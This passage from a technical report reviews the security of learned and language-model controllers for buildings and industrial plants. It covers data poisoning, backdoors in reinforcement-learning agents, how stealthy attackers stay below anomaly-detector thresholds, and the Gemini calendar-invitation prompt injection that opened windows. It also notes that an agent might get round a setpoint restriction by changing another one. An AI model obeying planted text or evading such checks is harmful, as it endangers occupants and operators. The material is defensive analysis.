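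Something similar happened in the building trials. The limit of 45°F applied to a sensor on the shared supply pipe, but each chiller controlled its water temperature using its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. BCOOLER therefore set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the pipe sensor's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered, and they are right if the pipe sensor was accurate. But if the chillers' sensors were accurate instead, the water was 2°F over the limit, and no check based on the pipe sensor's reading could have revealed it.

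The fixed range on the setpoint would still have held, because it doesn't depend on any sensor. BCOOLER could not have set a chiller to supply water warmer than 52°F, however wrong the pipe reading was, though that bound is loose, at 7°F above the limit. In the tank, a stuck level sensor would also disable the Simplex monitor, but it would not affect a separate float switch.

Adding more computers doesn't protect a learned controller from every fault. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) examined hardware faults in controllers that store their learned values in a table. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one corrupted value damaged less than 4% of the table but made vehicles wait 148 times as long. Keeping three copies of the table and taking a vote among them corrected the faults in the tests, but it could not protect the inputs because all three copies share them.

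### How much damage false readings did in simulation

An attacker who falsifies readings has to choose between a large effect and a low risk of discovery. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measured this trade-off on learned controllers for a home battery, in a simulator that uses recorded weather and electricity data. With true readings, a controller cut the building's electricity consumption to 88% of what it was without a controller.

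Untargeted interference changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but raised consumption only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most of the new decisions were slightly worse. An attack that steered the controller towards the worst available decision at every step raised consumption to 3.27. But this attack shifted temperature readings by several degrees each time, and Broda-Milian and colleagues call it obvious.

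They then shrank the changes until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the false readings from the true ones. Consumption still rose by nearly 10% with the most exposed type of controller. Because that controller started near 0.88 of the level with no controller, the rise wiped out most of the saving but left the building slightly better off than without it. Restricting a controller to 20 fixed charging levels made it more robust. It lost about 3%, and it worked almost as well in normal use.

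The false readings also changed more from one hour to the next than real ones do, and the test detected them once it compared successive readings. An anomaly detector might do the same, but it would have to work from historical data, whereas the researchers had the true readings.

These numbers don't apply to a distillation column. A home battery that charges at the wrong time can do only limited harm, and it has no equivalent of a pressure vessel. A coordinated attack on many batteries would be more serious, because it could strain the electricity grid.

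### Tampered training data and changing equipment

An intruder who can alter the training data doesn't need access to the plant while it runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studied software that designs a controller directly from recorded plant data. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning and produces linear controllers, in which each correction is a fixed multiple of the measurements. The researchers falsified the records of a simulated batch reactor before the design step. The software reported a stable controller, which then drove the reactor ever further from its target. They also proved that the attack works against any linear controller the software might produce, and that the attacker needs no model of the plant.

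A plant with a single measurement shows how a controller can be stable on paper and unstable in use. Suppose that a deviation from the target grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step if nobody acts. A correction of −1.2 times the deviation cancels it. Now let falsified records describe a plant in which the deviation flips to the opposite side at each step, which is a factor of −1. The right correction for that imaginary plant is +1 times the deviation. On the real plant, the result is

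1.2 + 1 = 2.2,

so the deviation more than doubles at every step, and an error of 1 degree becomes more than 50 degrees after five steps.

The software's stability check uses the same false records, so it can't detect the attack. Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the records are consistent with a possible plant. But in their simulation the falsification grew exponentially within a 15-step record, so an engineer who compared that record with a second archive would have a good chance of noticing. The attack also leaves the live sensors accurate, so a Simplex monitor would detect the growing deviation and could switch to the safe controller in time.

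Backdoors are harder to find because a controller with one behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so it can pass every ordinary test. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports planting backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents by altering less than 0.05% of the training data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a small real robot, with a printed pattern as the trigger. Neither experiment involved a building or a plant.

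Equipment also changes without any attacker. During the building trials, dirt and mineral scale gradually made chillers less efficient, and cleaning restored them at once. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when staff recalibrated the sensors. Engineers repeatedly changed the software that passed on BCOOLER's instructions. Daily retraining helped the controller keep up with these changes, but it would also train the controller on any tampered data within a day. Each retraining also makes the previous day's safety tests out of date.

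Early versions of the models predicted energy use quite accurately, but their predictions didn't depend on the controller's actions, because the conventional rules had hardly varied those actions in the historical data. Luo and colleagues therefore tested new models against a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood, such as the extra power it takes to run two chillers when one would do.

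At Yokkaichi the model stays fixed until engineers replace it. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's interview with plant staff, a new version began operation after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both may be true if engineers improved a model that would have worked anyway. But then the stable year that followed is weak evidence of how the original model would have performed after the modifications.

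Even the simple part of a Simplex design can go out of date. If the tank's owner installs a pump that delivers 1.2 cubic metres a minute, the water can rise by 3 × 12 = 36 cm before the valve closes, so a monitor set to switch at 25 cm would switch too late. Somebody has to redo the calculation whenever the equipment changes.

### When the cloud link fails

Losing the connection to a cloud-based controller is easier to handle than a false reading, because the local system can detect the loss without relying on water measurements, when an instruction due every five minutes doesn't arrive. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the site among Google's safeguards, with conventional rules as the backup, but they give no results from tests of cutting the link. With a controller like BCOOLER, the local loops would keep holding the last setpoints until the conventional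 rules took over. Cooling would continue, perhaps less efficiently, unless demand changed sharply in the meantime.

A partial loss is harder to handle. If one measurement is briefly missing, BCOOLER substitutes an older value, so for a while it works from a stuck reading. This does little harm in a chilled-water system, where conditions change slowly. In the tank, with the water rising at 8 cm a minute, a five-minute-old reading can be wrong by 40 cm, which is more than the monitor's 25 cm reserve.

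## Machine-learning attack detectors tested on a water treatment testbed

Learned controllers act on whatever their sensors report, which is a good reason to check those readings with an anomaly detector. The detector's usefulness depends on how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises for operators. Much of the published evidence on both comes from a small water treatment testbed in Singapore.

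### The plant and its recorded attacks

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a working, scaled-down treatment plant that cleans about 19 litres of water a minute. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, opened it in March 2015 with money from the defence ministry and guidance from the national water agency, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*.

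The water passes through six stages, each with its own PLC. It starts in a raw-water tank and then goes to pre-treatment, where pumps add chemicals to disinfect it and adjust its acidity. Ultrafiltration membranes remove solids and bacteria, and ultraviolet lamps destroy leftover chlorine. Reverse osmosis then removes dissolved impurities. The last stage stores the clean water and uses the reject water to wash the ultrafiltration membranes.

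In December 2015 the centre ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks, 26 of which each targeted a single sensor or actuator. iTrust now counts 41 attacks in the recording. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports that some attacks were meant to overflow or empty tanks, and others to break pipes or stop filtration. In one attack, the researchers held the level reading of the raw-water tank at a false value for 12 minutes with the outlet pump off, and the plant took nearly two hours to settle again.

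Researchers had few other datasets at the time. Plant owners rarely share their data, and most public intrusion datasets contained only network traffic, not physical measurements. Mississippi State University had released data from small laboratory rigs, but these contained unintended patterns that revealed the attacks. SWaT offered realistic measurements with every attack labelled, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark.

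### From prediction to alarm

Most detectors work in two steps, as *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes. A model predicts the next sensor reading from earlier readings and commands. The program then compares the prediction with what the sensor reports, and the difference is called the residual, *r*.

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual is too large. Urbina and colleagues call this a stateless test, and found that the vast majority of earlier papers used one. A stateful test also remembers small residuals. A common version keeps a running total:

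S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − b)

Here r(t) is the size of the residual at step t, and b is an allowance for ordinary noise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. Engineers set b slightly above the average residual in normal operation, because otherwise S would climb even without an attack. The max keeps S from going below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the alarm in a later attack.

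Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests on a room-sized, six-stage treatment plant. Both tests raised an alarm when false acidity readings kept a pump dosing acid. Only the stateful test raised an alarm when the pump kept running but its status signal showed that it had stopped.

### How far a false reading can drift

In the 10-square-metre tank, with the water 50 cm below the rim, such a detector might predict the change in level once a minute from the two flow meters, with b = 0.5 cm a minute and a threshold of 5 cm. If the level sensor sticks while the water rises by 2 cm a minute, each residual is 2 cm and S grows by 1.5 cm a minute. S passes the threshold after four minutes, when the water has risen 8 cm and the operator has 21 minutes left to close the inlet before the tank overflows.

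A patient attacker can avoid the alarm. If the false reading falls behind the true level by exactly 0.5 cm a minute, S stays at zero. The attacker can also add a further 5 cm once, because S may rise to the threshold without exceeding it. After T minutes, the largest gap that stays hidden is

0.5 × T + 5 cm.

That comes to 35 cm after an hour and 50 cm after 90 minutes, when the water reaches the rim. The slow attack never triggers an alarm, but the detector has still helped, because the crude attack would have flooded the floor in 25 minutes.

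The calculation assumes that the attacker knows b and the threshold and can fully control the level reading for an hour and a half. It also ignores noise, which in a real tank would use up part of the allowance and leave less for the attacker. Most importantly, it assumes that the detector starts each prediction from the last reported level, so each false reading it accepts becomes the basis for the next prediction.

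Reducing b to 0.25 cm would cut the hidden gap after an hour from 35 to 20 cm, but ordinary noise would cause more false alarms. Urbina and colleagues proposed judging detectors by this trade-off. A poster on the work, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots the damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms, and stateful tests do better than stateless ones by this measure.

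### What neural networks add

An engineer can write the tank's model on one line. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators that affect one another across six stages, so writing down all their relationships would take a long time. A neural network can learn many of these relationships from recordings of normal operation, without examples of attacks, which few plants have.

One common design, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. It is trained only on normal data, so it tends to reconstruct unusual combinations badly. The reconstruction error serves as the residual, and it can expose an attack in which each reading is plausible by itself but the combination is not, as with the tank's stuck level and its flow meter readings.

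The alarm still depends on a threshold, so an attacker who keeps the error below it goes undetected. But with a machine-learning detector, nobody can calculate by hand how much an attacker can do without triggering the alarm, so researchers have to measure it by attacking the detector.

### Recall before and after concealment

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker could hide an attack from an autoencoder-based detector by falsifying readings. It used recordings from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university as the treatment testbed, with 82 sensor signals, and from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43. It compared the detector's recall, the share of attack time it flagged, before and after the attacker falsified the readings.

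| How the attacker hides the attack | BATADAL recall | WADI recall |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays old normal readings on all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Optimises all readings, knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Uses a neural network on all readings, not knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replays readings from one PLC only | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Optimises one PLC's readings, knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
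| Uses a neural network on one PLC's readings | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An intruder who controls every reading doesn't need machine learning, since replaying old recordings works at least as well. Partial control makes replay harder, because yesterday's readings from one part of the plant don't match today's readings from the rest. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals. Their results table is less clear-cut, since replaying one PLC's readings on BATADAL still cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. More worrying for defenders, an attacker who knew the detector could cut recall on WADI to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 signals.

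The team then repeated five of the recorded attacks on the live WADI plant. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed and none when they were.

In these tests, the attacker had a strong position between the controllers and the monitoring system, and time to record normal traffic. This is plausible, since the intruders at Petro Rabigh had months inside the network. Recall here is the share of attack time that a detector flags, and an operator may need only one alarm during an attack to start looking, so low recall doesn't mean that most attacks succeed unnoticed.

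### Inflated scores on SWaT

The same reasoning led researchers to a scoring rule that made their detectors look much better than they were. They usually report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged readings that really belong to attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Many papers first apply point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this as realistic because, in a plant, it matters whether the detector caught the anomaly, not how many times its score crossed the threshold.

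That reasoning is fair for attacks, but the rule still counts false alarms one reading at a time. This matters a lot in the SWaT recording. Goh and colleagues describe attacks that lasted up to an hour, but *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for about ten hours. It counts about 55,000 seconds of attack and 395,000 seconds of normal operation in the test days, so that one attack makes up about two thirds of the attack time.

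Now let a program flag one reading in 1,000 at random. It will almost certainly hit the ten-hour attack, and point adjustment then credits it with all 36,000 readings. It also flags about 395 normal readings. Even if it misses every other attack, which leaves about 19,000 attack readings undetected, its score is

F1 = (2 × 36,000) ÷ (2 × 36,000 + 395 + 19,000) = 0.79.

Random guessing scores even higher with a better choice of threshold. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues gave random scores to the SWaT data and got an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment. Without it, the F1 was 0.216, about what a program would get by calling every reading an attack. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that a random detector outscored the best real algorithm in its comparison on both SWaT and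 WADI. On WADI, the random detector scored 0.96 by flagging 0.17% of the readings.

High point-adjusted scores on SWaT are therefore close to worthless as evidence. Some recent work avoids them, such as *PhaseNet++* (2026), which evaluates a new SWaT detector without any adjustment. The newer scoring rules also seem sounder. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six other benchmarks and found that a random detector could not exploit any of the rules in a single run. But several rules failed when Lyu reported the best of many random attempts, so a good score also depends on how many versions the researchers tried.

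Live exercises are harder to game. In iTrust's Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS), participants attack SWaT in real time while researchers and companies test their detectors on it.

### False alarms per day

Operators care about how often an alarm interrupts their other work, but most papers report the share of normal readings that a detector flags. At one reading a second, a rate of 1% means 864 flagged seconds a day, which could be a single 14-minute alarm, 864 separate alarms, or anything in between.

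Erba and colleagues give a rare count of false alarms from a live plant. Their detector ran on WADI for seven hours without an attack and raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. That is about seven a day, although with only two events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to 25 a day. The table assumes that false alarms in other results also last ten minutes, so its last column is a rough guide.

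| Test | Normal time flagged | Time per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neural detectors on SWaT, threshold from training data (Shi and colleagues) | 78–80% | 19 hours | Almost continuous |
| One of the four, with a threshold that follows recent data (Shi and colleagues) | 3.3% | 48 minutes | 5 |
| GeCo on SWaT, threshold from training data (Shi and colleagues) | 1.3% | 19 minutes | 2 |
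| Autoencoder on recorded WADI data (Erba and colleagues) | 1% | 14 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| Autoencoder on the live WADI plant (Erba and colleagues) | 4.8% | 69 minutes | 7 |

Shi and colleagues computed a common score from each detector's residuals and set the threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On the test days, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal operation, because the plant's normal behaviour no longer matched the training data. The exception was GeCo, a program that derives process models automatically from normal operation. The recording lasted only 11 days, whereas a real plant would have to use its detector for years.

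GeCo also had the highest AUC on SWaT, at 0.887. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack reading higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. But on WADI, GeCo's AUC was only 0.675, while one of the neural detectors reached 0.886, so an owner can't choose a detector from SWaT results alone.

Updating a detector's model of normal operation can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the detector treat an attack as normal. Updating raised one neural detector's AUC on WADI from 0.450 to 0.785, but it lowered GeCo's AUC on SWaT from 0.887 to about 0.52, close to random guessing. SWaT's ten-hour attack is long enough for an hourly update to include part of it as normal data, and a slow drift like the one in the tank could have the same effect.

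When attacks are rare, even a few false alarms a day will far outnumber them. If somebody attacks a plant once in ten years, seven false alarms a day means about 25,000 for each real attack, and two a day means more than 7,000. Operators will learn to expect false alarms, so an alarm for a real attack has to look different enough for them to investigate. The alarms may still be worth having if they also reveal worn pumps and failing sensors, which are much more common than attacks.

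### Tests on reactor equipment

More recent tests have used other kinds of systems. The Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, circulates hot liquid sodium to test components for sodium-cooled reactors, without any radioactive material. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used 30 days of the loop's data from 214 sensors and setpoints. They altered copies of the recordings to imitate 15 kinds of attack at five levels of severity, and ran four detectors on each, for a total of 300 experiments.

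The best detector, a largely statistical method that looked for abrupt changes in each signal's statistics, reached an average AUC of 0.785. A recurrent neural network scored 0.636, a program that monitored relationships between sensors 0.621, and an autoencoder 0.580. The two neural designs did only modestly better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

Detection depended as much on the type of attack as on the detector. False readings that broke the laws of thermodynamics were easiest to find, with an AUC of 0.903. The AUC was 0.643 for replayed data and 0.592 for the hardest attack to detect, a gradual loss of precision combined with noise, which resembles an ageing sensor. In the paper's abstract, coordinated attacks across several sites are the easiest to find, at 0.739, which conflicts with the paper's results.

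Larger manipulations were often no easier to detect than small ones, and in some scenarios they were harder. This unexpected result suggests that the scores partly reflect how the researchers set up the detectors. The false data also never reached the loop's controllers. In a real attack, the equipment would have responded to the false readings, which might have given the detectors more to notice. Blakely and colleagues didn't report the number of false alarms per day, which can't be calculated from an average AUC.

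Detectors trained on known attacks can perform much worse on new data. For a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) trained programs on labelled events at Purdue University's small research reactor. On test data from the same experiments, the program that separated normal from abnormal operation scored an F1 of 99.7%, with six misses and no false alarms. On new data that included further falsified signals, its score fell to 86%, with 361 misses. Another program's score fell from 100% to 34%, with 5,981 false alarms.

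### Physical checks and independent sensors

Defenders can argue that an attacker must keep readings physically plausible as well as deceive the software, and the evidence partly supports them. Urbina and colleagues found that models which use correlations across sensors and over time leave a hidden attacker less room to act than models which treat each signal separately. They also found that a manipulated actuator is harder to hide than a false sensor reading. The Argonne results are consistent with this argument, since readings that physically contradicted one another stood out most.

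A better physical check solves most of this problem in the tank. The detector can keep a running estimate of the level from the flow meters, without resetting it to the reported level every minute. The residual is then the total difference that has built up between the reported and estimated levels. If the false reading drifts by 0.5 cm a minute, the residuals are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 cm and so on, and S passes 5 cm in the sixth minute, when the attacker has hidden only 3 cm.

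This works only if the flow meters are accurate. An inlet meter that reads 1% high at 0.6 cubic metres a minute adds 3.6 cm to the estimate every hour, or 86 cm a day, so somebody has to correct the estimate regularly against a level reading that the attacker hasn't altered.

A second level sensor avoids that problem. If it reads correctly and the detector allows a disagreement of 2 cm, the attacker can't falsify the first sensor's reading by more than 2 cm without being detected, however long the attack lasts. But the second sensor has to be independent, because an intruder who controls a PLC can falsify both sensors if they report through it. The WADI tests also show that control of a few related readings may be enough to evade a learned detector. Adding more signals to the same network gives the detector more to compare but may not make an attack much harder.

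The separate float switch can stop the water without detecting the attack. If it sits 10 cm below the rim, it stops the water after a rise of 40 cm, which the slow attack reaches after 70 minutes. A person who reads a gauge on the tank wall once an hour would find the gap at 35 cm or less, with the water still at least 15 cm below the rim, but an unstaffed pumping station has nobody to read the gauge.

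## Language-model assistants connected to building and plant controls

In 2025 three security researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open an apartment's windows, start its boiler and turn on its lights. Gemini runs on a language model, which reads text, whereas the learned controllers at Google and Yokkaichi read numbers from sensors. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them text. Automation companies now sell language-model assistants to engineers who program PLCs, and researchers are testing language models as operators of plants and buildings.

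### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describe how they hid instructions in an invitation's title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. The hidden text directed it to use Google Home, Google's smart-home service, once the user gave an ordinary reply such as "thanks". The user said thanks, and the windows opened. (TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore* calls them shutters.)

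Gemini already had some protection against this. A central model plans the work, and several agents each handle one service, such as the calendar or the home. The agents can't launch one another or see one another's working material. But the calendar agent has to pass its answer to the central model, and the answer contained the title. The central model can launch the home agent, so the planted text only had to reach the central model.

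The researchers attacked only their own accounts. They analysed 14 scenarios, from spam and deleted appointments to stolen emails and live video of the user, and rated each for impact and likelihood with a method adapted from a car-security standard. They rated opening the windows as critical, because a burglar could climb in or somebody could photograph the user at home, and attacks on the boiler and the lights as high. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rated high or worse, though the paper gives 73%.

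Nassi and colleagues then estimated the risk with five kinds of defence in place. The windows fell to medium, and the boiler and lights to low. The estimate for the windows is fragile, however. Likelihood is the average of six scores between 0 and 3, and with the defences it comes to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17,

just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One of the zeros assumes that an attacker would need months to prepare a way around the defences. If three weeks were enough, that score would be 1, the average would be 1.33, and the rating for the windows would rise from medium to high.

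Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, it thanked the researchers and called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed their attacks working. Google made Gemini require confirmation before risky operations, including controlling devices, and improved its filters for suspicious links and planted instructions. It tested these measures on the researchers' prompts and variations of those prompts, and deployed the measures before the paper came out.

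Android Authority (2025) reported that Google had fixed the specific flaws but that experts still considered similar flaws a serious risk. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the invitation as one example of a wider class of attacks. It also notes that the planted text works only if the assistant retrieves it, which an attacker can't guarantee.

### Why prompt injection works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is:

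P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token m).

The language model adds a token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The developer's rules, the user's question and the calendar entries all go into the same sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give more weight to the developer and the user, but this is a learned tendency that clever wording can overcome. The developer can't simply stop the calendar text from affecting the output, because the assistant needs that text to answer questions about the calendar.

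Input to a language model can change the task the model performs. A PLC, by contrast, keeps its program separate from its inputs, so a false level reading can make it open a valve at the wrong time but cannot change its program.

A language model may treat a sentence in a maintenance ticket as an order, much as some industrial protocols let a PLC accept a setpoint from any machine on its network. Digital signatures largely solve the problem for those protocols but help less with language models. A signature proves who sent the ticket, but it doesn't prevent the model from treating text in the ticket as an order.

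An assistant in a building or plant might read alarm text, maintenance tickets, equipment manuals and vendor email. Tenants and contractors write tickets, manuals often come from websites, and anyone can send an email that looks like it came from a vendor. Alarm text is harder to tamper with, because engineers set it inside the control system. But an intruder who controls one minor device could change the description it sends, and so pass text to an assistant that has much wider permissions than the device.

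A tenant's ticket about a hot office can't by itself change the temperature of the building's chilled water, but if an assistant can both read tickets and write setpoints, the wording of the ticket may be enough to change it.

*NRT-Bench* (2026) tests attempts to manipulate language-model operators over several turns of conversation in a simulated nuclear control room. The control room has 11 subsystems, seven of them safety systems. Silencing an alarm can be as useful to an attacker as moving a valve, so operators may suppress certain alarms only with documented approval.

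### Assistants that write PLC programs

Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R all offer conversational assistants inside their PLC programming software. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, point out that these products lack controlled evaluation data. Their prototype at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, programs a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. To write a working program, the model needed both a list of the machine's signals and an explanation of where the magazines of discs stood and which way the belt ran.

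The robot maker KUKA uses an assistant called SemaPLC in its own product environment. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in the company's internal projects.

These systems mostly write Structured Text, a PLC language that looks like ordinary computer code. Early research tried to improve on a model's first attempt. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) sent errors from compilers and verification tools back to the model. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several agents, and *AutoPLC* (2024) supplied vendor-specific examples. The tests have since become stricter. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a program's outputs with those of a correct one after every scan (one pass through the PLC's loop). *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues,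 2026) connects the program to a simulated machine and checks what the machine does.

| Work | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fakih and colleagues | Program generated successfully | 47%, rising to 72% with feedback |
| Liu and colleagues | Program compiles | 100% with three of four models |
| Liu and colleagues | Program passes the tests, best model | 8 of 16 easy tasks, 2 of 7 medium ones |
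| *AutoPLC* | Program compiles on two vendors' platforms | Over 90% |
| *AutoPLC* | Program passes formal verification | 78% of 23 tasks |
| Tu and colleagues | At least 80% of required properties verified | 72.6%, average of seven models |
| Chen and colleagues | Program compiles | 84%, eight models combined |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs correct after every scan | 72%, eight models combined |
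| Kim and colleagues | Simulated machine completes the job, GPT-5.5 | 84% of easy cases, 24.5% of hard ones |

Compiling shows only that the code follows the rules of the language. In Chen and colleagues' test, about one in seven programs that compiled still gave wrong outputs. Many of these errors were brief, so a check of the final outputs alone would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs. The models got 87% of the tasks right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80.

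Those results are for single blocks, and a plant program has many. If ten blocks each have a 72% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. An engineer will test and repair the blocks before using them, so this figure measures the remaining work more than the danger.

In a simulated-machine example from Kim and colleagues, a program makes a different kind of mistake. It closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If gripping takes longer than usual, the lift goes up empty. The commands are in the right order, but the job needs closed-loop control and this step is open-loop, because the program doesn't check whether the gripper is holding anything.

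In the hard cases, where separate jobs share equipment, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of tasks that involved moving devices and 32% of those that involved handling workpieces. A program could complete its job and still break a rule along the way. Each model had a single attempt, with no tools or feedback, and newer models have come out since, so a current assistant could probably do better than this.

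Four published workflows in which the model generates code and then checks it gave no consistent improvement on the simulated machines. In one failure, the program waited for a receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before releasing it, but the device could confirm only after the release. The generated checks contained the same error, so the program passed. A safety limit fails in a similar way when it relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller.

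The tests can be wrong. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues took from Agents4PLC and found defects in the answer keys for 43 of them. Tu and colleagues corrected the tasks, but a program can still earn their "verified pass" while falling short on one in five of its required properties. That may be reasonable for ranking assistants, but an owner would want to know which property failed.

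AI-written code has an advantage over an AI operator because the program stays fixed once an engineer has loaded it. Given the same inputs and internal state, the PLC responds the same way every time, and engineers can test the program before it controls any equipment. But if someone plants text in a manual that the assistant reads, the assistant could still write a wrong limit into the program, and the error would remain until somebody found it.

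### Language models as operators

Language models have almost no record in routine building operation. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of heating, ventilation and cooling published up to March 2026 in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They judged none of the uses ready for industry now, three ready for trials soon and 63 suitable only for research. Four studies reached a pilot, and none reported sustained use. They favour supervised jobs such as tidying up sensor names and answering operators' questions from documents.

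Simulations give a better idea of what an AI operator might contribute. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and tested it in 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Ordinary control loops kept the plant steady in normal operation, and 11 independent safety functions could shut it down. The AI agents could take actions such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed, but could not bypass the safety functions.

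With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. When the agent used any one of three of the four language models, with some check on its proposals, the plant stopped in five to eight. Four scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling that none of the single actions examined could fix, so five stops may be close to the best possible.

The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, show how much the type of check can matter. Its proposals led to 13 stops with no check, 15 with a second language model as judge, and seven with fixed rules. The rules checked whether the evidence supported an action, whether the agent had authority for it, and whether it fitted the plant's procedures and limits. Most of the damage in these experiments was lost production, because the safety functions worked whatever the agents did. An intruder like the Triton group would try to disable those safety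 functions.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints at a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. The agents brought the air to its target in 12 of 14 runs. Every command went through a safety layer of fixed code, which checked that the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, that the value was in range and that no person had recently made a change. The layer also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and required a wait between changes.

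### Errors without an attacker

A language model can refer to things that don't exist. In one of Joo and Kim's diagnosis trials, run on recorded data, two of an agent's 12 lookups were for entries that weren't there. A failed lookup does little harm, but an invented report that the water tank's inlet is closed could leave an operator unconcerned while the level keeps rising. A safety layer like Joo and Kim's would offer some protection. It reads each value back from the PLC after writing it and records every command, so anyone who checked the record could see that the change was missing.

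Units are another likely source of error. PLCs often store measurements as plain integers, and the scale and unit are in separate documentation. If the tank's setpoint is in millimetres and an assistant writes 80 to mean 80 centimetres, the PLC will let the tank drain to 8 centimetres. A range check should catch that, but it may miss a smaller mistake. Raising chilled water from 44°F by "2 degrees" gives 46°F if the degrees are Fahrenheit and 47.6°F if they are Celsius. BCOOLER's permitted range of 40 to 52°F would have allowed either.

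In tests on past records, Joo and Kim gave language models a description of the plant's sensors, couplings and known faults. For instance, one status flag could show normal operation while the drying unit was cycling abnormally. With the description, the models avoided the most tempting misreading of each task about 20 percentage points more often.

An agent may also look for a way around a restriction. If it can't lower one setpoint, for example, it might change another with the same effect, so the limits have to cover combinations of changes. The agent must also have no other route to the PLC.

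### Three levels of access

How much harm a bad output can do depends mainly on what the owner lets the assistant do with it.

| Access | A mistaken output can | An injected output can | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Mislead an operator | Mislead an operator on purpose, or leak plant data if the assistant can send messages | Other instruments, and the operator's own judgement |
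| Propose and approve | Put a bad change in front of an operator | Add a convincing reason for the change | The operator's check, then fixed limits |
| Write directly | Change equipment within seconds | Do so when the attacker chooses | Fixed limits, then independent safety systems |

Read-only access is safer, but it still carries risk. If an intruder falsifies readings, an assistant that explains them fluently could make an operator more likely to act on them.

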